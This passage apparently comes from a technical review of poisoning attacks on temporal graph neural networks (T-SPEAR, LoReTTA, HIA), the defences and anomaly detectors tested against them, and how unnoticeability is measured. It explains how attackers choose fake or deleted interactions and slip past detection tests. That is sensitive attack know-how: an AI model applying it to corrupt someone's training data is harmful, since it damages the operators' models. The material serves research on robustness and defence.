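However, the two experiments differ in more than the position of the fakes. On MOOC, TGN scored about 32 in the rerun and 48 or more in the original, so the rerun did much more harm with fewer fakes. Pal and colleagues' clean scores match those of Lee and colleagues to the decimal, including the spread between runs, which suggests that Pal and colleagues copied them. The comparison between random insertion and T-SPEAR is more reliable because both results come from the same rerun.

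### Does memory make a predictor easier to attack?

Lee and colleagues found T-SPEAR particularly effective against TGN and JODIE, which they attribute to the models' memories. A fake interaction changes the memories of both nodes. When one of them next has a real interaction, its altered memory becomes part of the message to a third node, so the error can spread. TGAT and DySAT have no memory to corrupt, and they can give a suspicious neighbour a low weight.

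Predictions depend heavily on memory. When Dai and colleagues set every memory in TGN and JODIE to zero on Wikipedia, accuracy dropped sharply. In the table above, clean test data also helped the predictors with memory most, raising scores under T-SPEAR by 17 points for JODIE and 10 for TGN, compared with 3 for TGAT and a slight fall for DySAT.

But memory alone doesn't explain the results. TGAT, which has no memory, lost 20.4% of its MRR on average, while TGN lost only 14.9%. JODIE, which lost the most, relies on its memory and doesn't use neighbours to correct it. TGN can offset a corrupted memory with the memories of recent neighbours. Its large losses in points on Wikipedia and MOOC may also reflect its high starting scores and the use of a TGN as the surrogate.

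The effect of a fake interaction on a node's memory also fades. If each update keeps 80% of the old memory and takes 20% from the new message, a single fake makes up 20% of the memory at first and about 2% after ten real interactions. Dai and colleagues found that disturbances to memory fade as a graph evolves, unless the neighbours' memories are similar. T-SPEAR counters this by injecting fakes throughout the stream. At p = 0.3, three of every 13 interactions are fake, so under the same update rule about 23% of the memory would come from fakes on average. Attention over the latest neighbours would face the same share of fakes, which may be why TGAT is not much safer.

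### T-SHIELD, a filter based on the same score

Lee and colleagues also proposed a defence, T-SHIELD, which trains a TGN on the poisoned stream while leaving out interactions that look fake. The model's own classifier scores every interaction, and T-SHIELD drops those that score below a threshold τ. The classifier is unreliable early in training, when a high threshold would remove many real interactions, so T-SHIELD starts with a low threshold and raises it gradually.

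A second part of T-SHIELD adds a term to the training loss to keep each node's vector from changing abruptly:

$$\mathcal L_{tmp}=-\sum_{(u,v,t)}\ \sum_{i\in\{u,v\}}e^{-0.01\,(t-t_i^-)}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(h_i(t),\,h_i(t_i^-)\big)$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is node i's vector at time t, $t_i^-$ is the time of its previous interaction, and sim is the cosine similarity. The weight halves every 69 time units. If those are seconds, as the lengths of the datasets suggest, the term has almost no effect when a node's interactions are more than eight minutes apart. The term added only 0.8 points on Wikipedia at p = 0.3, so most of the improvement comes from the filter.

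The table shows the effect of the full defence against T-SPEAR at p = 0.3. The last column gives the filter's AUC for telling real interactions from fakes:

| Graph | Clean TGN | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, T-SHIELD | Threshold, start to end | Separation of real from fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 60.0 | 76.1 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.864 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 48.2 | 53.9 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.674 |
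| UCI | 44.2 | 41.6 | 45.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.620 |
| Bitcoin-OTC | 48.3 | 45.2 | 47.2 | 0.0 to 0.1 | not given |

T-SHIELD recovered nearly four-fifths of the loss on Wikipedia but less than half on MOOC. Across the first three graphs and three perturbation rates, T-SHIELD raised MRR by 11.2% on average under T-SPEAR and by 5.3% under random insertion. Two defences adapted from static graphs, one based on matrix approximation and the other on the similarity of the two nodes' vectors, changed MRR by less than 2% under T-SPEAR.

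The filter probably removes some real interactions too. On Wikipedia, T-SHIELD scored 77.1 with 10% fake interactions and 76.1 with 30%. This small drop suggests it would score around 77 with no fakes, about three points below an undefended TGN. Lee and colleagues chose the thresholds by testing against random insertion and T-SPEAR, so an operator who had never seen either attack might choose worse ones.

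T-SPEAR picks the pairs with the lowest edge scores, and T-SHIELD deletes the interactions with the lowest scores, so an attacker who doesn't know about the filter produces the fakes it is designed to catch. An attacker who does know could choose the most damaging pairs that score above the threshold. On Wikipedia, where the final threshold is 0.9, only pairs that the model already considers very likely to interact would remain, and faking those interactions should do less harm. On Bitcoin-OTC the final threshold is 0.1, so nearly every pair except the very lowest-scoring would pass.

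The attacker can't see the defender's scores, so it would have to estimate them with the surrogate. But a fake that passes the low threshold early in training is treated as a true interaction, which raises its score and helps it pass the higher thresholds later. Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who plans around the filter, so 76.1 is the result against an attacker who ignores it.

LoReTTA, the later attack by Pal and colleagues, deletes influential interactions and replaces them with fakes, without using edge scores. On Wikipedia, one version lowered an undefended TGN to 66.2 and a TGN with T-SHIELD to 10.3, and only about 30% of the interactions that T-SHIELD's filter removed were fake. Random fakes aren't chosen for low scores either, and T-SHIELD coped with those, so the deletions are a likelier cause of the failure. Without the most informative real interactions, the classifier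 may give low scores to many of the remaining real ones, which the filter then removes as well.

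## Deleting and replacing interactions with LoReTTA and HIA

T-SPEAR only adds fake interactions. Two attacks published in late 2025 also delete real ones, so the predictor loses real evidence as well as learning from false evidence. LoReTTA, the attack by Pal and colleagues that defeated T-SHIELD, needs no surrogate model. *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (Jeon, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the High Impact Attack (HIA), which trains a surrogate to choose which interactions to delete and add. In both attacks, the attacker sees the operator's training data but not the model, and changes only interactions in the training period.

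### How LoReTTA picks interactions to delete

Pal and colleagues tested 16 rules for choosing which interactions to delete. Some score an interaction by its two nodes, using a graph of all interactions recorded up to that moment. For example, the degree rule deletes interactions between the nodes with the most connections.

Most of the other rules look for moments when the importance of nodes shifts. They use temporal PageRank, which rates a node by how often random walks reach it when the walks must follow interactions in time order. If $r^{(t)}$ lists every node's rating at time t, the drift at that moment is

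$$\delta^{(t)}=d\big(r^{(t)},\,r^{(t-1)}\big)$$

where d is a measure of distance. Suppose three nodes have ratings of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the next interaction changes them to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The cosine distance between the two lists is 0.24. A change to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 would give only 0.007. LoReTTA deletes the interactions at the moments with the largest drift until it reaches its budget.

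### How it fills the gaps

For each deleted interaction, LoReTTA adds a fake one. As in T-SPEAR, the fake interaction's time follows the distribution of real interaction times, and both nodes must have been active recently. LoReTTA also requires that the two nodes have never interacted before and that each has had an interaction deleted.

If the attack deletes Ann's edit of page 1 and Ben's edit of page 2, it can add an edit of page 2 by Ann and one of page 1 by Ben. Each user and page keeps the same number of edits, but both new pairings are false. The total number of interactions also stays the same, whereas T-SPEAR raises it by 30% at a perturbation rate of 0.3.

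The attacker doesn't have to train a model to find unlikely pairs, because any new pair works. On Wikipedia, LoReTTA took about six minutes, while T-SPEAR took 72, including the time to train its surrogate model.

The rules on node activity and degree can conflict. When Pal and colleagues counted a node as recently active for only 400 seconds, every fake interaction followed the activity rule, but node degrees drifted early in the stream, when few nodes were active. With 1,800 seconds, the degrees matched, but some fake interactions broke the activity rule.

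### Whether a replacement counts as one change or two

The paper defines the budget as

$$|E'|+|\tilde E|\le\Delta=\lfloor p\,|E|\rfloor$$

where E′ is the set of deleted interactions, Ẽ the set of added ones and p the perturbation rate. Under this definition, a replacement costs two changes. The procedure doesn't follow it. The first step deletes Δ interactions, which uses the whole budget, and the second adds one fake for each deletion. The pseudocode in the appendix also sets the number of additions by the gaps that the deletions leave.

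So LoReTTA counts a replacement, which is a deletion and an addition, as one change, and it makes twice as many changes as its own definition allows. The appendix isn't explicit about which count the experiments used, but no step in the procedure halves the number of replacements. HIA's budget is worded the same way, but its limit does cover deletions and additions together.

The difference is large at a rate of 0.3. Wikipedia has about 110,200 interactions in the training period:

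| Attack on Wikipedia's training data | Deleted | Added | Total changes | Share of the result that is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SPEAR | 0 | 33,100 | 33,100 | 23% |
| LoReTTA, following its steps | 33,100 | 33,100 | 66,200 | 30% |
| LoReTTA under its printed budget, or HIA with an even split | 16,500 | 16,500 | 33,100 | 15% |

### What the 29.47% averages

Pal and colleagues report that LoReTTA lowers performance by an average of 29.47% across four graphs and four predictors at a rate of 0.3. That figure is the mean of the four "up to" results in their abstract, which are 42.0% for MOOC, 31.5% for Wikipedia, 28.8% for UCI and 15.6% for Enron, a record of emails among 184 people.

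Three of the four figures are the points of MRR that TGN lost under the version of LoReTTA that lowered its score most. On MOOC, for example, TGN fell from 61.8 to 19.75. The Wikipedia figure instead matches the percentage fall, from 80.5 to 55.2, under a less damaging version. Under the most damaging version listed for that dataset, TGN lost 26.5 points. The average therefore seems to cover only TGN, mostly under the most damaging version, and to mix points with percentages.

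Measured as a percentage of the clean score, the damage is larger. There are 14 pairings of predictor and graph, because DySAT and TGAT ran out of memory on MOOC. Averaged over all 14, the five main versions of LoReTTA lowered MRR by between 37% and 49%, and T-SPEAR lowered it by 24% when it altered only the training data. The table gives TGN's MRR:

| Graph | Clean | T-SPEAR | Deletions only, between quiet nodes | LoReTTA, random deletions | LoReTTA, five main versions |
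|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 69.8 | 50.5 | 62.1 | 54.1 to 67.5 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 30.9 | 29.7 | 17.4 | 15.4 to 17.5 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 29.1 | 19.8 to 30.7 |
| Enron | 27.9 | 27.2 | 47.6 | 27.5 | 12.3 to 20.3 |

The choice of which interactions to delete matters more on some graphs than on others. On Enron, random deletions followed by replacement had almost no effect, while the degree rule more than halved TGN's score. On UCI, random deletions did about as much damage as the best rules, and on Wikipedia they did more damage than three of the five main versions.

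Seeing more of the graph didn't always help the attacker. On Wikipedia, the PageRank version lowered TGN's score to 61.2 when the attacker saw 20% of the training data, but only to 67.4 when the attacker saw 80%. Pal and colleagues suggest that rules of this kind also delete redundant interactions around central nodes, which can help the model.

### Deletion with and without replacement

Wikipedia is the exception to LoReTTA's lead, since deleting interactions without replacing them generally did more damage to TGN and DySAT on that dataset. Pal and colleagues attribute this to Wikipedia's division into subject areas. Deletions remove the informative edits within each area, but the fake edits then link separate areas, which may accidentally help the model generalise and so undo part of the harm. They also note that the deletion-only baselines obey the budget but none of the other constraints.

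The baselines are an imperfect test of this explanation. The degree baseline deletes interactions between the quietest nodes, while LoReTTA's degree rule deletes those between the busiest, so the two differ in more than the replacement step. Random deletion follows the same rule in both cases and makes a fairer comparison:

| Predictor and graph | Clean | Random deletion | Random deletion, then replacement |
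|---|---|---|---|
| JODIE, Wikipedia | 63.2 | 40.1 | 24.2 |
| DySAT, Wikipedia | 66.6 | 41.6 | 48.1 |
| TGN, UCI | 44.2 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
| JODIE, UCI | 24.9 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| TGN, Enron | 27.9 | 41.0 | 27.5 |

On Wikipedia, replacement weakened the attack on DySAT but lowered JODIE's performance by another 16 points. If fake edits across subject areas help a model generalise, the benefit depends on the model.

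On Enron, deletion alone improved every predictor. TGN's score rose from 27.9 to between 41.0 and 53.8, depending on the deletion rule. The dataset has 125,235 emails among 184 people, so many of the emails may be redundant. Still, a gain of almost half from random deletions is surprising, and some other difference between the runs could have contributed to it. The gains also make LoReTTA look stronger in the paper's significance tests, which count how many of 11 baselines it beats. LoReTTA beats all 11 on Enron, but five of them only delete interactions, and those five improved the predictor.

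Deletion also demands more of an attacker, since removing other people's edits from a training set takes access to the operator's data.

### Four defences

Pal and colleagues tested four defences on TGN at a rate of 0.3. Two are the static-graph defences that Lee and colleagues had tried, a low-rank approximation and a similarity filter. The other two are T-SHIELD and a version of it with only the filter. The ranges cover the five main versions of LoReTTA:

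| Defence | Wikipedia (clean 80.5) | UCI (clean 44.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 to 67.5 | 15.4 to 17.5 |
| Low-rank approximation | 40.3 to 48.9 | 33.7 to 34.5 |
| Similarity filter | 17.9 to 32.1 | 7.4 to 8.1 |
| T-SHIELD, filter only | 9.1 to 11.3 | 5.7 to 6.3 |
| T-SHIELD | 9.6 to 11.4 | 5.5 to 6.1 |

On Wikipedia, every defence reduced performance. On UCI, T-SHIELD left TGN barely better than a model that ranked the true interaction at random among 100 alternatives, which would score about 5.1.

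The low-rank approximation defence roughly doubled TGN's score on UCI and recovered 62% to 66% of the performance lost to the attack, so the paper's claim that LoReTTA withstands all four defences is too strong. When Lee and colleagues tested the same defence against T-SPEAR, it raised TGN's score on UCI from 41.6 to 46.5.

The filters removed mostly real interactions, with fakes making up 29% to 42% of those removed. If 30% of the training data was fake, deleting interactions at random would have done nearly as well.

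### Four anomaly detectors

An operator could also look for fake interactions before training. Pal and colleagues ran four detectors that need no labelled examples. MIDAS detects sudden bursts of similar interactions, F-FADE models how often pairs of nodes interact, and AnoEdge-L and AnoEdge-G use compressed summaries of the stream. Each detector scores every interaction, and the operator flags those that score above a threshold.

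They set the threshold by Youden's method, which maximises the share of fakes flagged minus the share of real interactions flagged. This requires knowing which interactions are fake, so a real operator would probably do worse. Each cell gives precision (here the share of flagged interactions that were fake) and then recall (the share of fakes flagged):

| LoReTTA version | F-FADE, Wikipedia | F-FADE, UCI | AnoEdge-G, Wikipedia | AnoEdge-G, UCI |
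|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1.00 / 0.28 | 0.98 / 0.44 | 0.39 / 0.55 | 0.32 / 0.44 |
| PageRank | 1.00 / 0.30 | 0.98 / 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.55 | 0.34 / 0.48 |
| Drift by cosine distance | 1.00 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.74 | 0.59 / 0.82 |
| Drift by Jaccard distance | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.28 / 0.84 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.84 |
| Temporal EdgeRank | 1.00 / 0.15 | 0.26 / 1.00 | 0.29 / 0.73 | 0.44 / 0.67 |

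Pal and colleagues conclude that LoReTTA is practically undetectable, because no detector had both precision and recall above 0.7. F-FADE's results on Wikipedia weaken that conclusion. Against the degree version of the attack, it flagged 28% of the fakes and almost no real interactions. If the attack added 33,100 fakes, F-FADE found about 9,300 of them. An operator could delete those and lose almost no real data, though the other 23,800 would stay in the training set. That many correct alarms would also be strong evidence of tampering.

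F-FADE's precision may come from LoReTTA's rule that every fake interaction must join a pair that has never interacted. F-FADE models interaction frequency, so it should flag such events as unusual.

On UCI, AnoEdge-G found 84% of the fake interactions in the Jaccard version, with a precision of 0.65. Deleting everything it flagged would also remove between an eighth and a fifth of the real interactions, which could hurt the model.

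Pal and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A detector that scored interactions at random would get a value equal to the share of fakes, which is at most 0.30 here, so the values around 0.5 that they treat as a sign of failure are above chance. Most of the Wikipedia values lie between 0.4 and 0.5, and AnoEdge-G reached 0.80 and 0.83 against two versions on UCI.

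The table also shows that F-FADE found every fake in the EdgeRank version on UCI with a precision of 0.26. If 30% of the interactions it scanned had been fake, its precision would have been at least 0.30, even if it had flagged all of them. Either the detectors scanned the whole record, in which fakes would make up 21%, or the attack added fewer fakes than its steps imply.

### How HIA chooses its targets

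HIA starts by training a TGN on the training data as its surrogate. The surrogate gives each pair of nodes an edge score, as in T-SPEAR, and each node an importance score. HIA then ranks the nodes by

$$\mathrm{Impact}(v)=0.5\,\Delta d_v+0.3\,C_B(v)+0.2\,d_v^{\text{intra}}$$

$\Delta d_v$ is the growth rate of node v's degree. A user who went from 40 to 60 interactions in ten hours has a growth rate of 2 per hour and ranks above a user with 500 interactions who gained five in the same time. $C_B$ is betweenness, which counts the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through v. It is high for a person who is the only link between two groups. $d_v^{\text{intra}}$ is the number of edges from v to its own community. HIA finds the communities with Leiden, a standard clustering algorithm.

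The three terms, as printed, have very different scales. If a node lies on the only shortest path between each of 1,000 pairs of nodes, betweenness adds 300 to its score, while a growth rate of 2 adds 1. The weights make sense only if the terms are first put on a common scale, a step Jeon and colleagues don't describe.

HIA assigns 60% of its budget to fast-growing nodes and 40% to nodes that bridge communities. It uses a surrogate model to score how plausible each interaction is. It deletes an interaction if at least one of its nodes is important and its score is above the 85th percentile of real interactions. It adds an interaction if the pair's score is below the 10th percentile of a sample of pairs that never interacted.

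The 85th percentile also limits deletions. Only 15% of real interactions can score above it, so at a perturbation rate of 0.3, deletions can use at most half the budget.

### What HIA achieved

Jeon and colleagues tested HIA on five graphs and the same four predictors. At a rate of 0.3, it lowered MRR by an average of 35.55% over the 20 pairings of graph and predictor, compared with 23.70% for T-SPEAR and 14.69% for random changes. The abstract describes HIA's average as its maximum, but the reductions ranged from 16% for TGAT on Reddit to 65% for JODIE on Wikipedia.

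HIA sometimes does only slightly better than random changes. On Reddit, HIA lowered TGN's score from 72.6 to 49.5, while random changes lowered it to 51.3. Results varied between runs by 1.8 and 1.4 points, so the two are hard to tell apart.

They also removed parts of the attack to see how much each contributed, using TGN on Wikipedia:

| Version of HIA | TGN's MRR |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 46.3 |
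| Fast-growing nodes only | 46.8 |
| Bridge nodes only | 47.9 |
| No community detection | 50.1 |
| Deletions only | 50.9 |
| Additions only | 52.5 |
| Random choice of nodes | 55.9 |
| Choice of nodes by degree | 63.4 |

The full attack's score varied by 2.1 points between runs, so there is little evidence that dividing the budget between two kinds of node helps. Choosing the right nodes and combining deletions with additions both matter much more.

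Deletions alone did slightly more damage than additions alone. If the 85th-percentile rule still applied in that test, the deletions-only version made at most half as many changes, so each deletion would have done about as much damage as two additions.

Jeon and colleagues tested the two simpler ways of choosing nodes on all five graphs. They describe HIA's impact score as consistently better, but on LastFM, choosing nodes by degree lowered TGN's performance from 26.7 to 16.2, while HIA lowered it only to 18.6. They credit HIA's community term with disrupting LastFM's clusters, yet choosing by degree did more damage there while ignoring communities. LastFM has 1.3 million interactions among 2,000 nodes, so each node takes part in about 1,300 on average. In a graph that dense, a node's number of interactions may be a good guide to its importance.

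HIA has a perturbation budget but no other constraint to keep its changes unnoticed. Jeon and colleagues measured how noticeable the changes were after attacking the Wikipedia dataset. The altered graph's structure diverged from the clean one by 0.014, compared with 0.012 for random changes and 0.025 for T-SPEAR. About 0.4% of HIA's changes broke the time order, compared with 1.3% for T-SPEAR. They did not run an anomaly detector on the altered graph, and they left tests against defences to future work.

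### Whether the published scores are comparable

LoReTTA's 29.47% and HIA's 35.55% measure different things, so HIA's higher figure doesn't show that it is the stronger attack. Measured as an average percentage fall, the damage from each of LoReTTA's five main versions exceeds 35.55%, though over a different set of graphs. The two papers share two graphs, Wikipedia and MOOC. HIA did more damage to all four predictors on Wikipedia, while LoReTTA did more to TGN and JODIE on MOOC.

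T-SPEAR could serve as a common yardstick, since both papers report it. But the original attack altered every period, while the rerun by Pal and colleagues altered only the training data. Jeon and colleagues say that HIA alters only the training data, but some of their T-SPEAR scores are identical to those of Lee and colleagues. The table compares two of their rows with the original results. The three middle columns are simple baselines that choose edges by a graph statistic:

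| Results | Clean | Random | Preference | Degree | PageRank | T-SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIA paper: TGN on Wikipedia | 80.5 | 72.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 | 66.9 | 60.0 |
| T-SPEAR paper: TGN on Wikipedia | 80.5 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 | 66.9 | 60.0 |
| HIA paper: JODIE on Reddit | 37.4 | 23.8 | 29.3 | 26.2 | 26.6 | 22.8 |
| T-SPEAR paper: JODIE on MOOC | 37.4 | 23.8 | 29.3 | 26.2 | 26.6 | 22.8 |

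For TGN on Wikipedia, five of the six averages match, as do their spreads between runs, and only the result for random changes differs. Across Wikipedia and MOOC, the T-SPEAR score is the same in five of the eight pairings of predictor and graph.

The HIA paper's six averages for JODIE on Reddit equal the original averages on MOOC, and Lee and colleagues didn't test Reddit. The spreads differ, at 2.0, 0.6, 3.9, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.9 in the original and 0.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 in the HIA paper. The HIA paper doesn't explain the match. Its own MOOC row for JODIE has different numbers, starting from a clean score of 31.23.

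The choice of T-SPEAR score can change which attack looks stronger. The table gives TGN's MRR at a rate of 0.3:

| Attack | Wikipedia | MOOC |
|---|---|---|
| T-SPEAR, original, all periods altered | 60.0 | 48.2 |
| T-SPEAR, as listed in the HIA paper | 60.0 | 48.2 |
| T-SPEAR, rerun on training data only | 69.8 | 32.1 |
| HIA | 46.3 | 38.0 |
| LoReTTA, five main versions | 54.1 to 67.5 | 19.8 to 30.7 |

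On Wikipedia, HIA does more damage than both the original and rerun T-SPEAR results, and the gap is larger against the rerun. On MOOC, it does more damage than the original but less than the rerun.

The rerun's clean scores for Wikipedia, MOOC and UCI match the original ones to the decimal, so they may not have been measured again. On these three graphs, random additions to the training data lowered MRR by 34% on average. On Enron, which Lee and colleagues didn't test, they lowered it by only 3%. Enron is much denser, which could explain part of the gap. But if the rerun's predictors would have scored lower on clean data, every percentage fall on the other three graphs is too large, including LoReTTA's. Training the four predictors on clean data in the same set-up would test this.

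Running times also need careful comparison. Jeon and colleagues report that T-SPEAR takes 22 seconds against TGN on Wikipedia, while Pal and colleagues report 4,299 seconds, which includes training the surrogate. The HIA paper treats that training as a one-time step and excludes it from its complexity estimate for the attack.

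## Whether small changes go unnoticed and leave the right answer unchanged

Papers on graph attacks use "unnoticeable" for two different claims. The first is that the graph's operator would not detect the change, and the second is that the change leaves the right answer the same, so a different prediction is a mistake. With a picture, a person can check both claims by looking. If a photograph of a cat looks the same after an attack, the change is unnoticeable and the correct label is still "cat".

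Plotting a graph with several thousand links can't show whether an attack would go unnoticed, because almost any change would be hard to see. Li and colleagues plotted Cora before and after their attack on the variational autoencoder and called the changes unnoticeable, partly because they were hard to make out among the other links.

Most of the careful work on both claims concerns node classification. It applies to links only by argument.

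### Getting past the standard tests

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, examined four scores that researchers use to show that an attack is hard to detect. One is the degree-distribution test that Lin and colleagues applied in their attack on SEAL. The other three use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D=\max_x\,\big|F_{\text{clean}}(x)-F_{\text{attacked}}(x)\big|$$

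F(x) is the share of nodes whose value is at most x. One test uses the node's degree as the value, another uses its clustering coefficient, and the last uses its homophily, which is how closely its features resemble those of its neighbours.

An attacker has to change a lot of edges to make D significant. For two graphs of 2,708 nodes, the size of Cora, D must exceed about 0.037 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so about 100 more nodes must cross the same degree in one direction than in the other. Adding 5% more edges to Cora adds 264 edges, which have 528 ends. If the attacker spreads those ends evenly over nodes with one to six edges, only 88 nodes cross each degree and D stays below the threshold.

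Jo and colleagues built an attack that exploits this slack. It runs projected gradient descent with four times the real budget to get a pool of candidate edges, then picks from the pool one edge at a time, always taking the edge that raises the score least. At a perturbation rate of 4% on Cora, it picks 211 edges from a pool of 844.

Compared with the ordinary attack, this cut the four scores by 64% to 100%, and three of them by at least 97%. The attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect on classification accuracy, and against two of the tests it did slightly more damage. Apparently the pool contains many edges that do about equal harm, so the attacker can be selective.

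The scores also stayed near zero until the attacker had added 5% to 12% more edges, and none was significant below a rate of 10%. Passing one of these tests with a 5% budget is therefore weak evidence that an attack is hidden. T-SPEAR's limits on timing and recent activity are fixed rules too, and an attacker who knows such rules can follow them and still look for the most harmful edges.

### A detector that learns

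Jo and colleagues propose a measure called HideNSeek, which replaces the fixed rule with a trained model, LEO. LEO scores how likely each edge is to be genuine. It combines an ordinary GNN, a second GNN that works on a graph it has inferred, and a simple measure of how close the edge's two nodes are.

LEO trains on the attacked graph without labels showing which edges are fake. It treats existing edges as genuine and randomly drawn pairs of unconnected nodes as fake, and in each round of training it leaves out the existing edges with the lowest scores. HideNSeek is the AUC of LEO's scores for distinguishing genuine edges from fake ones.

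The table gives the AUC on Cora at a rate of 10%. The first three detectors use the same properties as the older tests, and the fourth compares the two nodes' features:

| Attack | Degree | Clustering | Homophily | Feature similarity | LEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random additions | 0.672 | 0.583 | 0.639 | 0.802 | 0.894 |
| DICE | 0.663 | 0.587 | 0.645 | 0.809 | 0.899 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.738 | 0.630 | 0.731 | 0.809 | 0.874 |
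| Structack | 0.880 | 0.590 | 0.730 | 0.842 | 0.941 |
| Meta-gradient attack | 0.549 | 0.644 | 0.682 | 0.840 | 0.894 |

Across six graphs and five attacks, LEO beat eleven other detectors in 23 of 28 cases. Three of the five exceptions involve projected gradient descent. On a graph of Wikipedia pages about chameleons, a detector that uses only degree scored 0.943 against that attack, while LEO scored 0.880.

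HideNSeek is also harder to evade. When the attacker added edges in the order that kept the score lowest, the best older test lost a share of its signal 1.4 to 6.8 times as large as HideNSeek did. At a rate of 2%, HideNSeek gave a substantial score in most cases, while the older tests gave almost none. But the attacker here only reordered edges that the original attack had chosen, because generating new ones for every budget took too long. An attacker who designed the edges against LEO from the start might do better.

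Even with a high-AUC detector, an operator may be unable to pick out the fake edges, because genuine edges greatly outnumber them. A detector with an AUC of about 0.88 might catch 80% of fake edges while wrongly flagging 20% of genuine ones. If an attacker adds 2% fake edges to Cora, the graph has 106 fake edges and 5,278 genuine ones. The detector would then flag 85 fake edges and 1,056 genuine ones, so only about one flagged edge in 13 would be fake. Computing HideNSeek requires the clean graph, so it suits a researcher measuring an attack better than an operator trying to detect one.

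Link prediction adds a further complication because LEO is itself a link predictor. Like SEAL, it learns to separate existing edges from random absent pairs, and it trains on the poisoned graph. None of the five attacks in the table targets a link predictor. An attack that caused the operator's predictor to accept fake edges might cause LEO to accept them too, although leaving out the lowest-scoring edges should help.

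### Keeping neighbours alike

Homophily has become a constraint in its own right, mostly for attacks that inject new nodes. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* defines the homophily of a node u as

$$h_u=\mathrm{sim}\Big(X_u,\ \sum_{j\in\Gamma(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\Big)$$

where X holds the features, d is the degree and sim is a measure such as cosine similarity. An attack satisfies the constraint if the distribution of h over all nodes moves by no more than a set amount.

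The constraint exists because injected nodes tend to be easy to detect. The attacker adjusts a new node's features to mislead the model about its neighbour, and under the paper's assumptions each step makes the two nodes less alike. Their similarity can eventually turn negative, and a defender can then remove the attack by deleting every edge between dissimilar nodes.

The paper's remedy adds a term to the attacker's objective that rewards homophily. This is a penalty and not a hard limit, because a strict rule would throw out nearly all the injected edges. The table shows the accuracy of the best defence of this edge-deleting kind when the attacker places new nodes at random and optimises their features. The last column is a neural network that ignores edges altogether:

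| Graph | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, homophily rewarded | Network without edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.1% | 52.6% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 74.9% | 74.7% | 69.1% | 65.6% |
| Computers | 93.2% | 84.9% | 79.3% | 84.1% |
| Arxiv | 70.8% | 68.2% | 55.4% | 52.5% |

On Cora, the constraint lets the attack push the defence, which was almost unharmed before, below the performance of a model that ignores the graph. The constraint only slightly weakens the attack on models with no defence, much as Jo and colleagues found for the standard tests, and it makes the attack much stronger against defences that rely on similarity.

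A feature-similarity constraint makes sense only where neighbours resemble one another. On a graph of Wikipedia pages about squirrels, where linked pages mostly belong to different classes, the feature-similarity detector of Jo and colleagues had an AUC between 0.45 and 0.52. The constraint can't apply to the three graphs in the original tests of the iterative gradient attack, because they have no node features.

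### When the best answer changes

An undetected attack may still change the right answer. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, studied this on synthetic graphs, because researchers who define how a graph is generated can also work out the best possible prediction.

They generate each graph by assigning 1,000 nodes at random to two classes. They join two nodes with probability 0.63% if the nodes share a class and 0.15% if they don't, which gives a node about four edges, as in Cora. Each node also gets features from one of two overlapping distributions, one per class, and K sets the distance between them. At K = 0.1 the features are nearly useless for telling the classes apart, and at K = 5 they are nearly enough on their own.

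Each neighbour from a class multiplies the odds for that class by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. At K = 1, typical features multiply the odds for the right class by only about 1.65. For a node with three neighbours from its own class and one from the other, the odds for its own class are 4.2² × 1.65, or about 29 to 1. If an attacker adds three edges to nodes of the other class, the odds fall to 1.65/4.2, or about 0.4. The other class is then about two and a half times as likely, so a classifier that switches its answer is making the best use of the graph it was given.

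Gosch and colleagues linked each test node to as many nodes of the other class as the budget allowed, and checked whether the best classifier changed its answer. The table gives the percentage of nodes for which it did:

| Budget per node | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edge | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 edges | 35.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 edges | 58.5 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
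| The node's degree | 75.7 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

A budget of degree plus two, which follows Zügner and colleagues, was enough at K = 1 to change the best answer for 99.4% of nodes. For each of these nodes, at least one permitted change altered the best answer, but others may not have. The same budgets also permitted changes that fooled a model without altering the best answer. But a researcher who counts every changed prediction within the budget as a failure will include some correct predictions.

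A model can also err by keeping its prediction when the best answer changes, which Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness. A network that ignores edges is the extreme case. No edge flip can change its prediction, so it gets a perfect score on every robustness test that only flips edges.

They measured how much of each model's apparent robustness was of this kind, using a budget equal to the node's degree. For a GCN at K = 0.5, the share was 30.3% under a weak attack and 11.4% under the stronger attack from Zügner et al. (2018). Combining the GCN with label propagation cut the share under the weak attack to 20.9% without hurting accuracy. Under strong attacks, ordinary and corrected robustness ranked the models in the same order, so the error matters most in tests with weak attacks.

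On Cora-ML, a real citation graph, most of a GCN's predictions did not change even after several times as many changes as the node had edges. For half of the nodes with a single edge, the prediction stayed the same after more than ten changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the GCN is over-robust on this graph, but they can't confirm it because nobody knows the best classifier for a real graph.

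For links, it matters that the procedure that generates the graph assigns each node a class before adding any edges. The attacker's edges therefore change the best guess anyone could make from the graph, but not the class itself.

### The case for counting edges only

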